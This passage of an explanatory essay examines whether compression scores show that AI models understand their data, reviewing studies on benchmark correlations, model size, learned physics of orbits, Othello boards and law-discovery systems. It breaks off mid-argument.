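The ranking reverses in the last column of the table. Chinchilla's parameters take 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending the model along with the compressed file makes the message 140 times as long as the original. On text like Wikipedia, Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so it would need about 950 gigabytes of such text to make up for its size. Llama 2 is a tenth as large and compresses almost as well, so Chinchilla would need about 21,000 gigabytes to make up for its extra size over Llama 2. Delétang and colleagues conclude that for any amount of data there is a best model size, and that a larger model increases the combined length of the model and the compressed file.

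A prequential code avoids sending the network's weights, because the receiver trains an identical network while decoding. The programmer Fabrice Bellard has built compressors that work this way. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that such methods need 0.85 bits for each byte of Wikipedia, or 10.6% of the original size, against 2.58 bits for gzip. Chinchilla reaches 8.3%, but its training data included Wikipedia, which may explain part of its small lead.

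Most people who use compression to compare models ignore the models' size, arguing that it becomes negligible with enough text. This is reasonable for general text, but many sciences will never have 950 gigabytes of comparable records.

### Compression and exam scores

If compression is a sign of understanding, models that compress text better should also answer more questions correctly. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 31 publicly available models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained to act as assistants.

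Huang's team collected three sets of text, each of roughly 100 million characters: web pages, mostly Python code from GitHub, and mathematics preprints. The texts dated from June to October 2023, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. The team measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens of different lengths, which makes bits per token hard to compare. They then tested the models on 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, of which five covered knowledge and common sense, three covered programming and four covered mathematics.

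The average benchmark score fell almost in a straight line as bits per character rose. The Pearson coefficient was −0.93, where −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line, and the line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points. The coefficient was −0.951 for TriviaQA, −0.890 for MMLU, and −0.881 for HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The relationship was weaker on HellaSwag partly because the models already averaged over 80%, which left little room to tell them apart.

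The compressed text has to match the subject being tested. MMLU draws on real exams and textbooks, and when Huang and colleagues measured compression on textbooks instead of web pages, its correlation with MMLU scores strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930. The correlation was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. A test of chemistry would therefore have to use texts about chemistry, but not very many. In the general knowledge test, the correlation stopped improving at about 3 million characters, the length of a few long novels.

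Huang and colleagues call the linear relationship a universal principle, which is too strong. Only general-purpose models took all the exams, so the overall coefficient is based on at most 19 models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison for programming with newer models and at first found no clear correlation.

Xuyang's team thought the tests were to blame. Base models often wrote correct programs in a format that the marking software couldn't read, or left placeholders such as "todo" where the code should be. Some had also trained on examples that resembled the tests. So the team trained each model briefly on the same 4,995 examples of properly formatted answers, and stopped once the marking software could read at least 99% of its answers. On one benchmark, blank answers from the model StarCoder2-3B fell from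 136 to 1. The team also widened the tests to cover writing, explaining, repairing and reasoning about code in several programming languages.

After these changes, compression again correlated with scores, but the relationship was logarithmic instead of linear. Across models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the Pearson coefficient between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956. The average error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. In a logarithmic relationship, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor. If saving a tenth of a bit raised the score from 20% to 30%, saving another tenth would raise it to 45%. Such a curve looks straight over a short range, which may explain the earlier result. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%.

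Some of this fit comes from choices the researchers made. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted. The relationship was looser for single tasks, especially repairing code, and for the database language SQL. It failed on one multilingual benchmark, where some models filled their answers with repetitions and meaningless characters. The evidence for a strong relationship between compression and exam scores is still good, but its form is uncertain, so an examiner can't assume that a model that saves twice as many bits understands twice as much.

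### Size

Exam scores, like compression scores, are only signs of understanding. The two might agree because both depend on understanding, or because both depend on something else, and the most obvious candidate is model size.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 models compressed 14 categories of text. A formula based only on the number of parameters accounted for 91.5% of the variation between models. It predicts that a model with a billion parameters will compress text to 8.5% of its original size, and one with 100 billion to 6.2%.

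Model size alone could produce a correlation like the one Huang and colleagues found. If size accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression, the two have a correlation of about 0.96 in magnitude. If size also had a 0.95 correlation with exam scores, compression and exam scores would have a correlation of about 0.91 in magnitude, even with no relationship between them among models of the same size. Larger models very probably do understand more, so compression could still be a sign of understanding. But an examiner would learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the parameter count.

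Comparing models of similar size avoids the problem. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) collected data on this from 56 open models. They followed one small model, TinyLlama, through training. Its log loss on a mixture of texts fell from 3.29 bits per token after half a trillion tokens to 2.74 after 3 trillion. Its size stayed the same, so compression must also reflect what a model has learned.

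Yuan's team proposed a score called information capacity, which accounts for how much computation a model uses. It is roughly the number of bits the model saves per token, divided by the logarithm of the number of calculations it needs per token. The score mostly reflects the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. On several kinds of text, the Pearson correlation between information capacity and the average amount of text in a token was above 0.98.

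Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, compress the text almost equally well, to 8.6% and 8.7% of its size, but Llama's information capacity is 0.178 and GLM's is 0.229. GLM scores higher because its tokens are longer. They hold 34.82 bits of text on average and take 3.03 bits to encode, while Llama's hold 32.84 and take 2.82. The formula widens the gap by subtracting a constant 24 bits from the saving per token. Yuan and colleagues included the constant so that models of different sizes from the same family would get similar scores. Longer tokens make a model cheaper to run, which the score is meant to reflect, but they aren't evidence of understanding.

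Yuan's team also compared information capacity with exam scores among models that use 7 to 12 billion parameters at a time. MMLU scores followed information capacity much more closely when the test text was English than when it was Chinese or code. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0, Gemma 3 12B scored 61.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 83.4, and their information capacities on Chinese text were in the same order. Size can't explain this order, because the two models with 8 billion parameters had the lowest and highest scores. But three models are a very small sample, and tokenizers that suit Chinese probably explain part of the result.

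### Leaked questions and later training

Training on the exam questions inflates a model's score. Huang and colleagues checked for this by looking at the 20% of tokens in each question to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are high, the model has probably seen the question before. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen family appeared to have trained on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks, and on the test questions from one of them. They scored higher than their compression predicted, and the researchers excluded them from the calculation for mathematics. This improved the fit, but it seems fair because the evidence for a leak didn't depend on the fit.

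Compression tests are harder to cheat on in this way, because seeing the exam questions does little to help a model compress other text. A model can still get a misleadingly good score if it has trained on the test text, so researchers use recent text. Xuyang and colleagues used code from GitHub projects created between May and November 2024, and removed files that closely resembled others in case they were copies of older code.

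They also excluded text that AI models wrote, because it would favour models from the same family. One of Yuan and colleagues' five collections consists of programs that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote, and the Llama 3 family came second of the 11 families on it. Its rank may have nothing to do with who wrote the programs, as Llama 3 came third on all the English collections. But as AI systems write more of the world's text, examiners will find it harder to collect text that doesn't favour any model.

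The most serious difficulty is that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, improves a model's answers but usually makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, had an information capacity of 0.176 before post-training and 0.160 afterwards. Yuan and colleagues found that newer methods, which reward a model for good answers, worsen prediction more than older ones. One likely reason is that an assistant learns to predict tidy, helpful answers, and most text isn't like that. A compression test would therefore usually rank an assistant below its base model, even though the assistant is better at most of what people ask it to do.

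Huang and colleagues therefore tested only base models. Yuan's team cites earlier work showing that a base model's log loss predicts fairly well how the assistant made from it will perform. But companies keep many base models private, including those behind OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4, and an examiner who has only the assistant can't tell a poor grasp of chemistry from the effects of post-training.

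### Compression inside the model

A model might also compress the information it keeps internally about a text, an idea known as the information bottleneck. Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information the representations of 47 open models contain about the text that comes next, and divided this by how much they contain about the text that came before. A model with a high ratio has kept mainly what it needs for prediction. They then compared each model's ratio with its average score on six benchmarks, which include hard questions on science and mathematics.

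This ratio correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.52, which is significant with 47 models but much weaker than the relationship for text compression. The amount of information kept about the next token had almost no correlation with the scores on its own (0.08). Conklin's team also estimated how much the representations reveal about whether people preferred or rejected an answer, and this measure correlated with the scores at 0.76. The compression ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions, which the preference measure did predict.

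Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between MMLU scores and how tightly models group words into concepts, although they compared only 13 models. So the evidence that the best models have the most compressed representations is mixed, and an examiner would do better to measure how well models compress text. Conklin's results also suggest that it matters which information survives compression, as well as how much.

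### Asking for the shortest program

In the tests so far, the model's probabilities do the compressing, so nobody can decode the message without the model. If a system could state the regularity it had found, as Kepler did, others could use that description without the system. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks language models to do this by writing the shortest program they can that prints a given sequence of numbers exactly.

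One of their examples has 74 numbers and takes 592 bits to list. Gzip can't shorten it, because hardly anything in it repeats. But much of it is regular: one stretch rises in steps of three and another in steps of five, and each takes 24 bits to state as a rule. A program for the whole sequence takes 320 bits, most of which list the irregular numbers at the start. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, because it can't predict a pattern until some of it has appeared, and it gives a low probability to the number that breaks the pattern.

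The real data in the test are a million bytes each of human DNA, Wikipedia text and speech in three formats, cut into sequences of 128 bytes. Yoran's team also generated artificial sequences by running random programs in a small language they wrote, so they knew that a short program existed for each of these. They recorded how often a model's program printed the right sequence. For correct programs, they also divided the length of the gzipped program by the length of the gzipped sequence. A ratio above 1 means that gzip alone compressed the sequence better.

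| Data | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, length ratio | Llama 3.1 405B, correct programs | Llama 3.1 405B, length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 1.34 | 35.6% | 1.66 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 1.43 | 15.0% | 1.66 |
| Speech, summary features | 83.8% | 1.33 | 29.6% | 1.58 |
| Human DNA | 50.3% | 1.73 | 24.8% | 2.06 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.2% | 1.94 | 6.5% | 3.17 |
| Artificial sequences | 44.7% | 1.65 | 33.3% | 2.18 |

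GPT-4o wrote a correct program for 83.8% of one kind of speech data. When the researchers read a sample of correct programs for real data, more than 95% of them just listed the numbers, compared with about 20% for the artificial sequences. The percentages for real data therefore mostly measure how accurately a model copies a list. Every ratio in the table is above 1, so on average neither model compressed any kind of data better than gzip did, partly because gzip compresses short Python programs poorly.

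Yoran and colleagues also trained their own models on a million artificial sequences, each paired with the program that generated it. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new artificial sequences, and these programs were on average 0.56 times as long as gzip's compressed output. On real data, it wrote correct programs for at most 0.1% of sequences. It had learned to recognize very well the operations the researchers built into their programming language, such as reversing or interleaving lists, but speech and DNA don't come from those operations.

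In this test, a short program that prints the sequence proves that the system has found a short description, and an examiner can run the program without the model's parameters. The test is weaker on real data. At the usual 16,000 measurements per second, 128 bytes of 8-bit speech last 8 milliseconds, and there may be no short program for so little data. Gzip compressed 8-bit speech to 62% of its size in pieces of 128 bytes, and to 40% when given a million bytes. A poor result on such short pieces is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could find regularities in speech.

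The models tested are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, did about as well as GPT-4o. The test has a public leaderboard, but there don't seem to be any published studies of newer models' results. Many failures were slips, such as repeating a number too many times, which a system can now catch by running its program and checking the output. The low scores therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit on current systems.

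*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) tests a related ability in more recent models, namely whether their predictions favour sequences that short programs can generate. The paper lists 177,591 simple programs that print sequences made from three symbols, and gives shorter programs more weight. "Output 1 for ever" takes 3.6 bits and gets about 120,000 times the weight of a 20-bit program in which each symbol depends on the two before it. An ideal predictor uses these weights, while a simpler one only counts how often each symbol has appeared. The study compared both predictors with 26 versions of models, which have 0.8 to 35 billion parameters and include some trained to reason. It concludes that the models compress statistically and don't approximate the ideal predictor. All of them are small by current standards, so this may not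 hold for the largest models.

### Scoring a whole system in bits

People increasingly use language models as part of larger systems that search for documents, run programs and check their own work. A model's log loss does not account for these steps. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose measuring the whole system by the number of bits it needs to reconstruct a target, such as a chess move or the answer to a question.

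As in a two-part code, there is a sender and a receiver, but each is now a complete system with its own models and tools. Before any message is sent, they agree on the following, none of which counts towards the length:

- the task statement, such as the question to be answered;
- the receiving system, including the exact versions of its models and tools;
- the standard for an acceptable reconstruction, which may be looser than an exact copy;
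- the rule for random choices, so that both sides get the same output from the same starting number;
- the limits on computing time and on the number of attempts.

Only the message about the particular case counts. If the receiver must reproduce the output exactly, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many outputs would be acceptable, the sender can try the receiver's system with different random seeds and send the first seed that works. With up to 32 attempts, the seed takes 5 bits, plus 1 bit to indicate which method the sender is using. If all attempts fail, the sender uses arithmetic coding instead.

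To find out what a component contributes, Qin and Zhang compare the average message length with and without it.

| Task | Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written backwards | a tool that reverses text | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | a program that lists the legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Hidden parts of a protein | a related protein as a template | 201 per protein | 117 per protein |
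| Any working member of a protein family | feedback on why an attempt failed | 403 per protein | 28 per protein |
| Answers to questions | relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

Scoring in bits can show progress that a success rate misses. In the experiment on the hidden parts of proteins, the chance of guessing all the hidden parts correctly is practically zero with or without the template, but the template makes the correct answer about 2^84 times as probable. An examiner could score systems in bits on scientific problems that none of them can solve yet, to see which is closest to a solution.

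In other cases, the bit count adds little information beyond the success rate. In the experiment on protein families, the system failed 32% of the time without feedback and 2% of the time with it. A success takes about 6 bits and a failure more than a thousand, because after a failure the sender has to encode the whole protein. Nearly all of the drop from 403 bits to 28 therefore comes from the lower failure rate.

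The most important factor in this scheme is what the two sides share in advance. The program that lists legal chess moves saves 3.3 bits per move, all of it from rules that a programmer wrote down. Similarly, a system with access to a program based on Newton's laws would need very few bits for the positions of Mars, even if it understood nothing about planets. Qin and Zhang's subtraction partly solves this, because removing the program would show how much it saved. But when components depend on each other, the amount credited to each depends on the order in which the researchers add them. The subtraction can also be unfair to a system that wrote the program itself during the test.

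The result also depends on how strict the standard is and how much computing the sender can use. Qin and Zhang had a system compress short children's stories into summaries from which the receiver could rebuild an acceptable version. The messages got longer when an acceptable version had to keep the conflict, the events and the ending as well as the characters. When the sender could try 64 summaries instead of 1, the average message fell from 292 bits to 128, and most of that gain came from the first 8 attempts. A language model judged which versions were acceptable, so its mistakes affect these figures. The experiments are small, and sending starting numbers works only if the receiver's tools give the same results each time, which rules out tools like live web search.

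## Whether accurate predictors have found the law behind the data

A score in bits measures how well a system predicts. To test whether a good predictor has also found the law behind the data, researchers need cases where they already know the law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the computer scientist Keyon Vafa says that systems that do well on such tests would deserve more trust on problems where "we don't really know what the truth is". Vafa's own test case was the motion of planets.

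### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had up to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. It was the same kind of network as a language model, but its tokens were coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that every planet stays where it is. By the usual conversion of errors into bits, this saves about six bits per coordinate.

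The team then tested whether the network made its predictions using Newton's mechanics, in which a planet's next position depends only on the state, meaning the current masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A learner that uses these mechanics should give similar answers for two planets in nearly the same state, even in an unfamiliar task. So the team made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the state. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset, training it a little further on the new task, and examined its answers for other planets. They call this an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

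Vafa's team tested more directly whether the network had learned Newton's law, under which the force between a star and a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance. They fine-tuned the network on the correct forces for 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for short formulas to find one that matched the network's predictions. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's.

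One of the five was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the planet's mass. No planet in the simulation has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so this formula gives practically the same force for every planet at every distance. The experiment shows that the network's forces followed no simple law that the search could find. The five formulas are not evidence of five strange laws in the network, because a formula search returns something even when no short formula fits, and the result then depends on chance features of the sample.

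As a control, the team gave a very simple method the true state of each system. The method estimated each force from the two most similar examples, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its answers all five times. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simple method received the planets' masses while the network saw only positions, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. It did no better, and the search returned a formula in which the force falls exponentially with distance and doesn't depend on the second body's mass.

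They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. All three models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Whether the test erased the physics

Fine-tuning changes the network that the examiner wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argued that fine-tuning had destroyed the physics the network had learned. They froze the original parameters and fitted a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. The weights were the same for every planet and every moment, so the probe itself could compute very little. The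 table gives the results on 50 sets of solar systems outside the range of the training data.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Weighted sum of the frozen network's internal numbers | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning weakened the network's information about the planet's speed and distance from the star but preserved its information about mass. Internò's team attributes this to narrow data, because every star in the fine-tuning examples they reconstructed had the same mass. That criticism fits Vafa's test on our own solar system, but it fits the larger test less well, because the stars there differed in mass by up to a factor of ten.

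Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò's team trained networks to predict a simulated supernova, and the networks predicted it badly. Linear probes for the energy of the gas reached correlations of at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because it taught the network to predict the energy.

The reply gives only partial evidence that the network learned Newton's law. A formula search on the linear probe's forces found a term that falls with the square of the distance, but the formula added this term to a remainder instead of multiplying it by the masses. A probe also shows only that information is present in a network. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that when several different descriptions of the state can be read from the same internal numbers, a probe can't show which one the network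 relies on. Both findings could therefore be right, because the network may contain the information needed to calculate forces without using it to learn a new task.

### Kepler's laws or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a cause of the failure in the tokens. A network needs accurate distances to apply an inverse-square law, but one that receives coordinates as 7,000 separate tokens starts with no information about which values lie close together. After 20 billion tokens of training, Vafa's network had learned the positions only roughly. A linear readout of its tokens accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

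Liu's team trained new, smaller networks on exact coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions the networks could see, and used linear probes to measure how much of the variation in the forces, and in the size and shape of the ellipse, the networks' activations explained.

| Past positions visible | Forces | Ellipse | Long-range predictions |
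|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | less accurate |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | more accurate |

They call the network that sees 2 positions Newtonian and the one that sees 100 Keplerian. The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds, because the design almost forces it. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, so the network only has to calculate how much the path will bend, which is the force per unit of mass. Every star in these data also had the same mass, so the network could not learn from them how a heavier star would affect a planet's path.

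The Keplerian network predicted better because it could average out noise over 100 positions. An examiner using log loss would rank the network that encodes ellipses above the one that encodes forces.

For these data, that ranking is correct. In both teams' simulations, the planets follow exact ellipses, because Vafa's team left out the pull of the planets on each other and Liu's orbits have only one planet. Kepler's laws, with one constant for each star, describe such data completely, so Newton's theory can't compress them any further. The very low loss of Vafa's network was therefore good evidence that it had found something that predicts about as well as Kepler's laws over the range of its training data. It wasn't evidence about whether the network had learned forces, because a network without them could have done equally well. Liu and colleagues suspect that a force-based network would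 cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

### Enough of the board

Othello offers a similar test without physics. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Researchers train networks on lists of moves without showing them the board or the rules, and the networks predict legal moves more than 99% of the time.

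Freeborn thinks such a network keeps track of the board, based on experiments that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the first network's internal numbers, and it made errors on only about 2% of squares. They then altered those numbers to change the probe's reading of one square. The first network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the network uses the information.

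Vafa and colleagues are more doubtful. They fine-tuned networks to output the whole board and found that the boards were often wrong, but that the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to work out the legal moves. This should be expected, because log loss does not improve when a network distinguishes two situations that lead to the same predictions, such as planets of different masses on the same orbit.

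Vafa's team also ran their probe on Othello. They fine-tuned networks on arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, then checked how much more often a network gave two games the same label when the games had reached the same board than when they had reached different boards. They write that networks with better probe scores did better on new tasks, such as saying which player has more discs. For three such tasks, the paper gives the sizes of the correlations between probe score and accuracy across ten networks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but not their direction. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so the networks with better probe scores did worse. An untrained network with an extreme score accounts for much of the largest correlation, but all three stay negative without it.

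The same was true of the network most like a language model. After training on moves, it answered the question about discs correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a copy without that training, even though the copy had the better probe score. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

### Fractured understanding

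Freeborn's definition of understanding can describe these mixed results, because under it a system understands particular properties of its target, and to a degree. The orbit network could understand where planets go without understanding the forces on them. Compression is necessary for this kind of understanding but not sufficient, because the regularities must also hold under relevant changes. To rule out memorization, Freeborn suggests checking that the system's model doesn't grow in proportion to the number of training examples, as a lookup table does. The definition deliberately leaves out knowledge of causes, which Freeborn treats as a further kind of understanding.

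One of Freeborn's worked examples compares two neural networks trained on Tycho Brahe's sightings of Mars. The first turns a date directly into a position in the sky by drawing smooth curves through Brahe's points. It reproduces the sightings and captures real regularities, including the planet's periodic backward motion, but nothing in it corresponds to an orbit. The second places Mars and the Earth on orbits around the Sun and calculates where Mars would appear. Training only has to find a few numbers, such as the orbit's period and its eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle). It found a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, compared with modern values of about 687 and 0.093.

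The second machine understands more, on Freeborn's account, but much of the credit belongs to whoever built the ellipse into it. Freeborn concedes this and replies that Kepler didn't search through all possible curves either. That reply has some force, though the machine only filled in the numbers of a law that somebody else had stated, which is much easier than finding the law.

Freeborn trained a network without such help, using 4,481 parameters and points in and around a ring-shaped surface. The network reproduced the ring, including its hole, as a patchwork of small flat pieces, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. A formula with only two adjustable numbers describes the ring exactly. The network had captured a real property of the shape, but its description was long and made of pieces that don't correspond to anything a geometer would name.

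The fractured understanding hypothesis describes this pattern. Freeborn gives several reasons to expect it: large networks are flexible enough to fit data with a patchwork, training by small improvements tends to find a patchwork before it finds a single rule, and once the patchwork has made the loss low, there is little pressure to replace it. The philosopher Ioannis Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it lends no support to the others. A network that has memorized sums on a clock with 113 hours is monstrous, since getting 110 + 5 right is no evidence that it will get 7 + 9 right. After grokking, the network uses one procedure for all its answers.

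In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues proposed a related idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which Freeborn cites. They argue that ordinary training tends to split one ability into disconnected, redundant fragments and tangle these with fragments of other abilities, which makes networks less robust and harder to adapt. Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained in the ordinary way to copy those pictures. The two kinds drew almost identical images, so a score based on output can't separate them. But in a bred network that drew a skull, changing one parameter could open or close the mouth, while a similar change in the trained copy distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning.

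### Programs that write down the law

Some researchers build systems that output laws, which avoids having to look for them inside a network. In 2019 Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark described an "AI Physicist" that learned from the motion of a ball through simulated two-dimensional worlds. Regions of these worlds had different laws, such as gravity, electromagnetic forces, springs or bouncing walls. The system kept several small theories and trained each to specialize in the region where it predicted best. It then minimized the total number of bits needed to describe a theory and its errors. Under this rule, replacing a parameter of 1.99998 with 2 is worthwhile if it saves more bits in the theory than it adds in errors. The system also stored its theories to try in new worlds.

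The system's prediction errors were typically about a billion times smaller than those of an ordinary network of comparable complexity, and it usually recovered whole-number and fractional parameters exactly. But the worlds it was tested on followed a few simple laws that suited its method. Liu and colleagues note that systems of this kind usually build in strong assumptions about the form of the law, which is partly why they succeed where general-purpose networks don't.

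AI Feynman, a formula-finding program that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark published in 2020, starts from a table of measurements and their units. It trains a network on the table only to find ways to simplify the search. If the network shows, for example, that the force between two bodies depends only on the difference between their positions, the program can drop a variable and look for a simpler formula. It recovered all 100 equations taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while a leading commercial program found 71. A later version measured both the formula and its errors in bits, and handled noise much better. The user still has to supply a table with the right variables, which makes the task much easier.

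In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to do without predefined variables or formulas. Their system, NEO, is given pairs of observations from before and after a change, and has to explain each change as a short program of steps that it invents itself. In one test, an object moves around a grid by one to three hidden moves. Some moves never occur on their own in training, so NEO has to work them out from combinations. The researchers take a program that NEO inferred from one pair, apply it to a different starting position, and check the result. The table gives the share of correct results when training included a third of the possible combinations.

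| System | Combinations seen in training | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol for each whole change | 98.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One list of numbers for each whole change | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| NEO | 91.1% | 93.3% | 84.5% |

The middle row shows why a good fit to the data isn't enough. That system reproduced the pairs it was explaining 97.5% of the time, but its explanations almost never worked on another pair because each one in effect contained a copy of the answer.

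NEO did much worse at arithmetic. Its task was to find the multiplications by 2, 3, 5 or 7 that turn one number into another, such as the six that turn 73 into 273,750. After training on programs of up to three steps, it produced programs of four to six steps that worked on a second pair of numbers only 2% to 4% of the time. Letting it generate 1,024 candidate programs and choose among them raised this to between 52% and 71%. Baek and colleagues conclude that NEO had learned the right steps but was bad at choosing long sequences of them.

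The NEO paper attributes part of NEO's success to the MDL principle, but its results make this doubtful. To decide how many steps a program should have, NEO multiplies the error after k steps by λ^k and picks the smallest result, so a λ above 1 penalizes long programs. In the grid world, program lengths matched the true ones when λ was 1, which puts no penalty on length, or 0.8, which rewards it. When λ was 1.2, success on new combinations fell to 16%. The likely reason is that this rule counts the steps in a program and ignores the size of the vocabulary. If "left, then down" has its own symbol, the program gets shorter but the list of symbols gets longer. A proper two-part code would count both. If a search for laws counts only part of the description, the shortest answer will be a table of special cases.

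### Benchmarks with altered laws

Newton's law appears thousands of times in language models' training data, so a model that states it correctly may only be recalling it. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore test whether models can find laws that don't hold in our world. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts language-model agents in simulated worlds with unusual forces. An agent places test particles, observes their noisy paths, and revises its guess about the law. According to the paper, earlier interactive tests mostly used familiar laws with changed parameters and told the agent which variables mattered, so they hardly tested the conceptual part of discovery.

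*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a simulated room with three balls and a grey tile. In one scene, everything behaves normally and the tile does nothing. Each of the other fourteen basic scenes changes one law. The normal scene is a control, because a system that reports a strange law there is probably guessing elsewhere too.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also uses real scientific data, and asks models for formulas that explain held-out observations better than the published ones. The paper argues that a law must respect physical constraints and behave sensibly over the relevant range, as well as being short and fitting the data well. For example, a short polynomial might closely fit an hour of temperature readings from a cup of coffee and still predict that the coffee will be boiling by the next day.

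The models found some laws, but not reliably, and they were better at generating candidates than at choosing among them. Their lists often contained a better law than the one they submitted, so a score for the submitted law measures how well a model chooses among candidates as well as its ability to find laws.

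## What a compression test for a scientific domain would have to specify

The benchmarks with altered laws are still exams, because they grade a system's answers. A compression test is worth the extra trouble only if it shows something an exam doesn't. The oldest argument for it is that it can expose a system that has only memorized the answers.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt². The formula ignores air resistance, so on an exam that mostly asks about times in the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. LOOK-UP's higher mark doesn't show that it understands falling objects better, because it has no answer for a time that isn't in its table.

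### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a similar problem for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type in an hour, with each reply modelled on what a fictional Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would pass the test, but the intelligence behind its replies would be Aunt Bertha's.

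Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed a stricter test in which the system would also need a "concise, compressed representation of the subject domain" (quoted in Sanghi and Dowe, 2003, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). They argued for this because people admire Newton, Darwin and Einstein mainly for inferring general theories from particular facts. A table of replies is enormous and contains no such theory.

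Sanghi and Dowe's program shows that being short isn't enough. It has about 960 lines of code, recognizes common types of IQ question by keywords, and applies a fixed rule to each. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine IQ tests, where the human average is about 100, but people had to retype most of the questions in a format it could read. It scored 59, 60 and 84 on three others, which relied more on language and general knowledge.

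Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that a long enough conversation already rules out the giant table, so nobody has to look inside the machine. The argument has three steps:

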